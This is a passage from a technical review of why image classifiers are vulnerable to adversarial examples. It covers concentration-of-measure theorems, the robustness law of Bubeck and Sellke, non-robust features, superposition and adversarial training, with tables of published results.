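A second theorem covers images whose values lie between 0 and 1, which fill a cube instead of a sphere. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, corrected a slip in its published statement. For ℓ2 perturbations, the corrected probability is at least

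1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where evenly spread points have density 1. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, but the diagonal of the cube has length √d. An ε of 10 would therefore be small for a 224 × 224 colour picture, whose cube has a diagonal of 388.

For ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, the usual size for CIFAR-10, the formula gives a negative number even when U is 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues found regions of the cube that nearly match their ℓ∞ limit, so a better proof wouldn't strengthen the general result much.

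Like the formula ε‖w‖₁, these theorems count perturbations that change the input's true class. Gilmer and colleagues' bound avoids this problem because it measures the distance to inputs that are actually misclassified.

In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assume that images come from a generator that, like many image generators, turns a list of k random numbers, each drawn from a bell curve, into an image. They also assume that the generator is smooth, for example that moving the list by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt. With this bound, if no label covers more than half of the images, more than 80% of them are within 2L of an image with a different label. When images are scaled to have the same typical length as the lists, about √k, a distance of 2L is 2/√k times L as a fraction of an image's length. With L = 1, that is 20% for k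 = 100 and 2% for k = 10,000.

Their result could also explain transfer without involving training. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a small share δ of images. The guaranteed share of images for which a single perturbation fools both is just 2δ lower than the share guaranteed for one classifier, provided that no label covers nearly half of the images. Accurate classifiers must agree on most images, so they would share many adversarial examples even if they had nothing else in common.

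Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with real networks on CIFAR-10, using a generator with k = 100. The table gives the perturbation size needed to change the label of a quarter of the images, as a share of a typical image's length. In the middle column, the altered image must be one that the generator can produce.

| | Altered image from the generator | Any altered image |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for any classifier | 10% | 10% |
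| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

The limit is about 500 times the perturbation that fools the ordinary network, so it can't explain why that network is so fragile. The true limit may be lower than 10%, since Fawzi and colleagues consider their estimate of the generator's smoothness conservative. They also proved that any classifier can be modified so that the smallest unrestricted perturbation that fools it is at least half as large as the smallest one that stays within the generator's images. The gap between the ordinary network's two figures, a factor of about 30, is therefore avoidable in principle, although the modification requires finding the closest image that the generator can produce, which may be hard.

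### Real images are not evenly spread

A sphere is the same in every direction, but MNIST digits vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The distance from a digit to a classifier's errors therefore depends on their location as well as their number. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an error region along the direction in which the digits vary most. It contained 1% of the digits, but the average ℓ2 distance from a digit to the region was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away on average. Another constructed region, along a direction of low variance, contained 0.01% of the digits and was 0.084 away. These results fit Tanay and Griffin's account of tilted boundaries.

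*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) gives a more systematic test. It searches for an error region of a given size that leaves as many images as possible beyond an attacker's reach. The best such region limits how robust any classifier with that error rate can be. In most of the settings tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even the best robustly trained models fell far short of the limit imposed by concentration of measure.

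Shafahi and colleagues themselves gave an example in which adding dimensions doesn't make robustness harder. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Any classifier for the small digits can handle the large ones by first averaging each block. Averaging shrinks a perturbation of ℓ2 length bε to length at most ε, so the best possible robust radius grows by a factor of at least b. Shafahi and colleagues proved that the factor is exactly b, the same as for the length of the image.

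Networks with ordinary training nevertheless became far more fragile as the digit images were enlarged, much as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found with enlarged CIFAR-10 images. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the increased fragility to a weakness in training, because the data allowed the same relative robustness at every size. With adversarial training, robustness did scale with image size, as their theorem predicts.

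Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, which have 3,136 values, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifier was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They suggest that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions. Photographs vary in more ways than digits, so their classes are more spread out and closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions.

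### More pixels make attacks easier

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption that classes are spread out on photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures. For each class, they found the smallest box that contained all its images and was aligned with the directions in which those images vary. At 96 × 96 pixels, where d = 27,648, the average box for a class of seeds had a volume of about e^(−2.91d), or roughly 10^(−35,000), compared with 1 for the whole cube.

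If a class fits into a box this small, its density must be at least 10^35,000 somewhere. At that density, the cube theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 160, which is nearly the full diagonal of the cube (166). The volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had only a few hundred original images in many classes and had to add tens of thousands of flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies. But the estimated volume would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the theorem to guarantee anything about barely visible perturbations.

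This allows for a robust classifier but doesn't prove that one exists. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Pal, Sulam and Vidal that a robust classifier requires at least one class to occupy an exponentially small share of the space. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, but nobody has a practical way to check whether photographs meet that second condition.

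The researchers then shrank high-resolution pictures to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, some with adversarial training or other defences. For the most robust network at each size, they measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool it on 90% of the images it normally classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, the mean squared change needed per value fell by a factor of about 6 for pictures of food and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures.

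The total ℓ2 distance rose because the larger images have many more values to change. For food, it rose from about 2.0 to 5.2, a factor of 2.6, while the length of the images grew by a factor of 6.25, so attacks became easier relative to the size of the image. If relative robustness had stayed constant, as the best possible robustness does for enlarged digits, the distance would have risen to about 12. But larger photographs also contain more detail, so the same rule may not hold for them.

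Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks. The trend appeared even though the data didn't meet the theorems' assumptions, so they suggest that geometry alone may not be enough to explain it.

They also extended the cube theorem to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. If the classifier assigns that label to a share V₀ of the cube, reaching it takes at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π) of extra distance. For a share of one in a thousand, this is about 1.5, regardless of the number of dimensions. The proof needs the same unrealistic assumption that classes are spread out, but the experiments showed a similar pattern. On food images, attacks aimed at a particular label required 3.6 times the mean squared change of attacks that accepted any wrong label at the smallest image size, and 2.6 times at the largest.

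### The regions that networks assign to a concept

Salvatore and colleagues propose another geometric explanation, which depends on what a network has learned. For each class, they consider all possible inputs that the network assigns to it with high confidence, usually above 90%. Most of these inputs look nothing like photographs. If the inputs assigned to "cat" extend through nearly the whole space of images, every picture of a dog is close to one of them.

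They estimated how many dimensions such a region has by starting from images of random noise and changing each one by gradient ascent until the network was confident. They then computed the participation ratio of the resulting samples,

(Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance along direction j. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 10.

| Network | Possible dimensions | Network's region | Natural images of a class |
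|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues used a simple model in which the region a network assigns to a class is an ellipsoid. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, a random point is about 22 away from an ellipsoid with few dimensions but only about 7 from one that has all 3,072. They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension that were further from random images. In the most robust networks, the participation ratio, a measure of dimension, was still about 250. For a few of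 their classes with the lowest ratios, samples generated from noise looked recognisably like dogs, horses or deer.

Training can change the dimension of these regions, but not the number of pixels. Salvatore and colleagues consider the regions' dimension the critical factor, rather than the dimension of the input space or of the data. If they are right, adversarial examples come from what networks learn in a high-dimensional space, and a training method that learned lower-dimensional regions could avoid them.

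The evidence for this is a correlation, and the sampling method may produce part of it. The samples start as random noise, which already varies almost equally in all directions. If a tiny change to the noise makes a network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and their participation ratio stays near the maximum. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how easy the network is to fool. The correlation also doesn't explain why training produces such large regions.

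### Smooth fits need more weights

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, used concentration of measure to show that a network may be too small to fit its data smoothly. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance. A classifier with a score of 1 and an L of 10 has a robust radius of at least 0.1. For m training points of length about 1 in d dimensions, they proved that a model with p parameters that fits noisy labels closely must have

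L ≥ √(md/p)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The data must show concentration of measure, and the parameters can't be astronomically large.

The proof first considers a single smooth function. On data of this kind, its output varies by only about L/√d between typical inputs, so it has a tiny chance, roughly exp(−md/L²), of matching m noisy labels. A model with p parameters can represent about exp(p) meaningfully different functions. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about md/L².

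A model can fit m labels with roughly m parameters, but by the formula, L is then at least √d. Fitting them with a constant L takes about md parameters, or d times as many. The robust network that Vardi and colleagues built by hand is about this size, with one hidden unit per training point and d weights per unit.

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, md is about 154 million. A Wide ResNet with 36 million weights would need an L of only about 2, which is hardly a restriction. For ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images of 224 × 224 pixels, md is about 190 billion, and a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights would need an L of about 87. These figures ignore the unknown constants and treat every pixel value as a separate dimension. Real images vary in far fewer directions, so the requirement is probably weaker in practice.

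The law applies whichever optimiser is used, because it limits what a network of a given size can represent. But it guarantees only that the function is steep somewhere, which may be far from most images. Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness. Vardi and colleagues showed this with a fragile network that had as many weights as their robust one.

### Robust classifiers that are hard to compute

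Even if a robust classifier exists and a network is large enough to represent it, finding it may take too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) studied this possibility in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*. They first proved that, for a broad set of tasks where a robust classifier exists, relatively few training examples are enough to find one, given unlimited computing time. A shortage of data is therefore not the main obstacle in those tasks.

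They then constructed a two-class task for which a robust classifier exists, but no efficient algorithm of a certain kind can learn one, even if the perturbations are small. A simple linear classifier is accurate on this task and easy to learn, but it isn't robust.

The result covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data, each known with a small error. Gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients is one of these algorithms, because the parameter gradient of the average loss consists of such averages. A gradient-free search that compares candidate networks by their average loss is another, so switching between the two wouldn't make the task feasible.

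Some algorithms work outside these limits by using the exact values of individual examples, and the theorem doesn't rule them out. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn also designed their task to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising objects in photographs is hard in the same way.

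## Models may rely on predictive patterns that people do not use

Pictures may contain faint patterns that predict the correct label but people never notice. Training for accuracy rewards a model for using any such pattern, and an attacker can reverse a faint pattern with an equally faint change. If this is why adversarial examples exist, they result from the data and the goal of accuracy, and any sufficiently accurate model would have them, whether or not it was trained with gradient descent.

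### Many weak signals against one strong signal

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple mathematical model of this. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

- The number x₁ is a strong signal. It equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d numbers is a weak signal. It comes from a bell curve with a small mean, ηy, and a standard deviation of 1.

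If p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak signal gives it only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak signals has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its sign is wrong only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the direction opposite to y, so it gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

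An attacker who can change every number by 0.06 can move the mean of this average from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same perturbation hardly affects x₁, which would have to change by 1 to reach zero. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, many small changes add up, but here the classifier would be less accurate without the small weights.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, at ε = 2η, any classifier with an accuracy of 1 − δ on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

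δ · p/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95, this is 19δ. A classifier with 99% accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy can have at most 76%. This is because the attack makes the weak signals look exactly as they would for the opposite label. On 95% of attacked inputs, x₁ is right and the weak signals indicate the wrong label. The same kind of conflict occurs in 5% of ordinary inputs, but there x₁ is usually wrong. A very accurate classifier must therefore follow the weak signals when they conflict with x₁, so it fails on the attacked inputs.

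This limit applies to every optimiser, architecture and amount of data. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, when the weak signals are slightly stronger, minimising the usual loss of a linear support vector machine gives over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives 95% accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, for any ε below 1.

They found a similar trade-off on MNIST. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label. Restricting it to the better-correlated pixels made it robust without adversarial training, and adding the weaker ones back raised accuracy but lowered robustness.

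The model may not fit real photographs, because it assumes that no robust signal is accurate enough. People recognise most photographs correctly and don't notice the perturbations, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues respond that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use patterns that people are insensitive to. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives another reason to be cautious about such simple data. In its setting, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy even after an adversary has made almost all its training examples look mislabelled, which doesn't happen with CIFAR-10.

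### Learning from images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real image collections contain weak signals of this kind, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, first defined them. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

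It is robust if it stays useful under the worst permitted perturbation:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can make this second average negative. In the numerical example above, a perturbation of 0.06 reduces the usefulness of x₁ from 0.90 to 0.84. The same perturbation reduces the usefulness of the average of the weak signals from 0.95 to −0.95.

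Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class. In one version the choice is random, and in another each class has a fixed target, so that every cat might get the target "dog".
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to the target class. For CIFAR-10, the perturbation had an ℓ2 size of 0.5, about 2% of a typical image's length.
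4. Label the altered image as the target class. To a person, it still looks like the original, so the label appears wrong.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered images with their correct labels.

The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
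|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is the stricter test, because a network that learned from the visible content of its training images would label cats "dog" and get nearly every ordinary picture wrong. The 43.7% accuracy in this version must therefore come from something in the perturbations that also predicts the labels of ordinary images.

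The version with random targets is less conclusive. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can change it by 0.1. Random labels remove its correlation with the label, but the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards each assigned label, which creates a small correlation that a new network can learn from. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in this version. With fixed targets, the perturbation is too small to reverse the feature's much stronger link to the wrong label.

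Another objection is that the new network just copies the old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that their experiment works across different architectures, so the new network can't be copying weights. It may be copying features, but then it would do well on new images only if those features were useful.

The experiment doesn't identify the patterns. Hendrycks and Gilmer showed in the same discussion that models can learn from the high-frequency part of images alone, which is fine detail that looks meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical article, suggests that people may not see sharply enough to notice such patterns, or may be unable to recognise features spread across a whole image.

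A boundary may tilt because low-variance patterns are useful, whereas Tanay and Griffin attributed strong tilting to overfitting. Suppose two classes have means of ±1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and means of ±0.03 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The most accurate rule weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 300. A typical input is then only about 0.033 from the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues analysed classes of this kind and showed that adversarial training acts as if the data varied more in the low-variance directions, which reduces the large weights.

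### What useful patterns explain about transfer

Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool separately trained networks. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that separately trained networks shouldn't share arbitrary quirks, so this transfer counts against what some people suspect, that gradient descent, as a crude search, leaves a network with arbitrary quirks on inputs outside its training set.

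Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks share weaknesses because they learn the same useful patterns from similar data. They trained five architectures on images perturbed against a ResNet-50, using fixed targets. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. This would be expected if transfer depends on how similarly two networks use non-robust features.

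However, the KKT theorems attribute transfer to what gradient training does with shared data, and this experiment doesn't rule out that explanation. All the networks were trained by gradient descent, so they could share its biases as well as the data.

The training objective also affects which patterns a network uses. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compares ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from unlabelled images. Contrastive learning matches different versions of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove noise. The researchers trained each model on a dataset built to contain only the non-robust features of a supervised network, then added a simple classifier. The table shows each method's accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet as a fraction of its accuracy with ordinary images.

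| Training method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

Adversarial examples transferred well between architectures trained with supervision but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when both models were ResNet-50s. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. Their results weaken the claim that every successful learner would share these features, but they don't show that the features carry no information. Each image in the non-robust dataset is mostly an unrelated picture with a faint pattern added, and training without labels does little to make a model learn that pattern.

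### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using features that other networks share. He trained a target network and ten others of the same design on CIFAR-10. He then chose perturbations that lowered

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the target network, fᵢ is one of the other ten, t is the wrong class and y is the correct one. Lowering this sum makes the target network give the wrong answer while the other ten keep giving the right one.

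The perturbations then almost never fooled a newly trained network. Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets, labelling each image as the next class in the list. The last two columns show how a new network trained on the perturbed images performed on ordinary pictures.

| Perturbation | Fools the target | Fools a new network | Predicts correct labels | Predicts shifted labels |
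|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to match the visible content to its shifted label, as a person would expect, and learned almost nothing from the perturbations. So a single network can have some adversarial examples that use shared, predictive patterns and others that don't. Ordinary PGD tends to find the first kind because the input gradient points partly along those patterns.

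Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile patterns. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10 pictures and are either all black (every value −1) or all white (every value +1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each value. A linear classifier can resist any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images, 10% of which had the wrong label, until it matched 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

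To match the wrong labels, the network's output has to change steeply near the mislabelled images, but not near typical test images. Each image has 3,072 noisy values, so two images of the same colour nearly always differ by more than 0.18 in at least one value. A function that made a tiny exception around each mislabelled image would match all the training labels and leave typical test images about 18 times further from an error than Nakkiran's network did. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 with Adam, a common variant of SGD. A ResNet18 may be unable to represent the less fragile function, but if it can, training produced a much more fragile fit to the same labels.

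Real datasets also contain wrong labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade, 2020) reports several in MNIST and CIFAR, including some on images that robustly trained networks failed to fit. But it reports that removing the wrong labels isn't enough to make a network robust.

In their response, Engstrom and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can come from overfitting and other faults, and say they never claimed otherwise. They argue that fixing those faults won't eliminate adversarial examples, because models trained in the ordinary way will still use non-robust features that improve accuracy. They also point out that Nakkiran's perturbations don't transfer and that a new network learns nothing from them, which strengthens the link between transfer and useful features.

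Ilyas and colleagues' new networks learned from adversarial perturbations, so the perturbations can't all be arbitrary quirks of one network. They also can't all come from useful patterns in the data, because Nakkiran's perturbations contain almost none.

### Ordinary training on altered images

Ilyas and colleagues also removed the fragile patterns from the training data while keeping ordinary training. They started with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they altered another randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same values in the network's last hidden layer as the training image did. The result keeps the features that the robust network uses. Any other features come from the random image, so they shouldn't predict the training image's label.

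A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was accurate on the original test set and had substantial robust accuracy. When the researchers built the dataset from an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from this experiment that vulnerability doesn't come from a specific training method. More precisely, the experiment disproves the claim that gradient training produces equally fragile networks whatever the data. Gradient descent could still play a part when the data are ordinary photographs, which contain both robust and non-robust features, because training determines how much the network uses each. The selection theorems of Vardi, Frei and their colleagues are compatible with this result because they apply only to certain kinds of data.

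The robustness may be smaller than it first appeared. Li, Wang and colleagues used AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks, to test networks trained on such datasets. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 14% and 19% for ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5. For ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255, it was 12.4% in one set of tests and 3.5% in another, compared with zero for training on ordinary images. Changing the data therefore improved robustness, but by far too little to show that the data are the only cause.

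### More features than neurons

Even a reliable feature may become fragile because of how a network stores it. Many researchers who study the inside of networks think of a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, the values its neurons produce. A layer with 20 neurons can have at most 20 directions at right angles to each other. It can still store more than 20 features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once.

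Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer's activations are then h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, and reading off feature j gives

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), summed over the other features i

The sum is interference from the other features. If 100 features share 20 neurons evenly, the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.2. An attacker who changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, choosing the directions so that the effects add up, can shift the reading for feature j by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, which is as much as switching feature j fully on would.

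Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 networks on data in which features were active between 10% and 100% of the time. Networks pack in more features when each is rarely active, because the features then interfere with each other less often. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition on the same kind of data, so in these small networks superposition and vulnerability each affected the other.

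In a real image classifier, they could test only how adversarial training affects superposition, not the reverse, because there is no known way to control superposition in such a network. They compared ResNet18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training, using sparse autoencoders, which try to split a layer's activations into a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the network's last stage, images perturbed with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images.

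Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't measure how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real networks. Their comparison also fits Ilyas and colleagues' account. If adversarial training makes a network discard non-robust features, the network has fewer features to store, so superposition would fall even if interference had never caused the vulnerability.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task that lets them check the true label after every attack. Each class has its own group of input values, and the correct answer is the class whose values have the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer units than there are classes. If W is the matrix that maps the input to this layer, and uⱼ and uₖ are the directions used to read off classes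 j and k, the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k points along

Wᵀ(uₖ − uⱼ)

The perturbations PGD found were almost parallel to this prediction, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the layer had one unit per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

The same experiments suggest another explanation for transfer, which is that the networks arrange their features in similar ways. When the input values were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred.

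Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. When this layer had two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlap between class directions largely predicted how an attack would affect the scores of the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16. These correlations measure how closely attacks follow the overlaps between classes, not how easy the networks are to fool. The overlaps also leave most of the pattern of attacks unexplained in the less constrained ten-unit networks, although features in earlier layers may interfere too.

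Training itself can create a bottleneck. In transformers without the narrow layer, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the number of directions carrying 95% of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So weight decay may push features closer together, even though it also removes leftover initial weights. Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that gradient training tends to use few directions, especially with a penalty such as weight decay. They argue that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

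### Different methods can give the same patterns different weights

In Tsipras and colleagues' model, high accuracy requires the weak signals, so the training method hardly affects whether an accurate classifier relies on them. The method matters more if a dataset also contains robust signals that are accurate enough. Ilyas and colleagues show that non-robust features are sufficient for moderate accuracy on photographs, but they do not show that high accuracy requires them. They also describe a simple dataset on which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training finds an accurate and fragile one.

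Tsipras and colleagues' model gives such a case if p is changed to 1, so that x₁ is always right, and the 10,000 weak signals keep η = 0.03. A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the logistic loss, with unlimited data. Each weight changes in proportion to the average of y times its input, which is 1 for x₁ and 0.03 for each weak signal. On a typical example, x₁ then contributes 1 unit to the score, while the weak signals together contribute 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 9. A perturbation of 0.06 to each weak signal can turn the 9 into −9, which flips the predicted label.

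Another method could change only the weight with the largest derivative at each step. It would change the weight on x₁ every time and produce a classifier that is perfectly accurate and resists any perturbation smaller than 1. Gradient descent would also come to rely mainly on x₁, but slowly, because the loss soon becomes very small. Both methods use the parameter gradient and the same data, but they give the weak signals very different weights. Feature averaging and simplicity bias are likewise preferences among patterns that all help to fit the data.

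The training method may also affect how features overlap in superposition. If a task needs more features than a layer has dimensions, some must overlap whichever optimiser is used, but the optimiser may influence which ones overlap and by how much. Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlaps between classes in transformers trained from different random starting weights, and they attribute this to the data rather than the path of optimisation. However, all these networks were trained with gradient-based methods, so the similarity can't show that another kind of optimiser would produce the same overlaps.

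## What happens when gradient descent stays and other ingredients change

Networks trained with gradient descent are often much more robust when researchers change the objective, the labels or the units, which suggests that gradient descent alone is not enough to make networks fragile. Vardi and colleagues proved that gradient flow leads to fragile networks, but their proof covers only ReLU networks trained with the usual classification loss on two labels.

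### Training on the worst case

The best-known change is to the objective. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues defined it, the network has to do well on the worst permitted perturbation of each example. In practice, each training step has two parts:

1. Run PGD on the current network to find a perturbation δ* of size at most ε that makes the loss on a training example as large as possible.
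2. Take an ordinary gradient step on the weights, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ, x + δ*, y), as if the perturbed input were the training example.

The second part works because, when one perturbation is worse than all others, the worst-case loss has the same derivative with respect to the weights as the loss at that perturbation. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. This is practical only because adversarial examples take little computation to find using the input gradient, so the defence depends on the search claim as much as the attacks do.

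For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation can be calculated without a search. It lowers the score y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, so the parameter gradient gains a term that pushes every weight towards zero at the same rate. In the variant of Tsipras and colleagues' model with a perfect strong signal, ordinary gradient descent at first pushes up the strong signal's weight in proportion to 1 and each weak signal's weight in proportion to 0.03. If the objective allows perturbations of 0.06, the push becomes about 1 − 0.06 = 0.94 for the strong signal and 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03 for each weak one. The weak weights shrink back towards zero, and the same optimiser learns a robust classifier.

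On photographs, adversarial training helps a lot but leaves a large gap between accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 test allows ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, reproduces a version of the leaderboard with entries up to 2024. The top network in that version, published in 2023, classified 93.27% of ordinary test images correctly and 71.07% of attacked ones. Newer networks may have passed it, since the best robust accuracy CodeSOTA gives for a 2021 network is 66.1%, about five points lower.

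For comparison, Nakkiran's PGD attack of the same size fooled an ordinary network on 99.6% of images. But under attack, the 2023 network still misclassifies almost a quarter of the images that it normally gets right, and its training used 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10's training set. Increasing robustness also tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trained two sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a parameter that balances the two. Raising it increased robust accuracy and lowered ordinary accuracy in both networks.

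These results count against the unqualified selection claim, because gradient descent finds much more robust networks when the objective rewards robustness. They also count against a strong version of the design claim, because Fawzi and colleagues' Wide ResNet became about ten times harder to fool after adversarial training, although its units were as easy to train as before. The remaining gap is harder to interpret, because we can't tell from a leaderboard whether the data don't allow a more robust classifier of the same accuracy, the network is too small, or gradient descent fails to find the weights with the lowest worst-case loss.

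### Labels that separate the clusters

Adversarial training tells the network directly to resist perturbations. Finer labels don't mention perturbations at all. In Li and colleagues' clustered data, a network that learns only two labels averages over all the clusters in each class. They also analysed a network that learns to name the cluster of each example. It has one output per cluster,

fⱼ(x) = the average of ReLU(wⱼᵣ·x) over the units r that belong to cluster j

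and the softmax function turns these k outputs into probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones gives a two-class answer again.

Averaging doesn't fit the new labels. Suppose there are ten clusters, five in each class. If every unit on the positive side has the same averaged weights, the five positive outputs are always equal, so the network can give the right cluster a probability of at most 1/5. Its average loss can't fall below ln 5, or about 1.6. To do better, it has to distinguish clusters within a class, which the two-class task didn't require.

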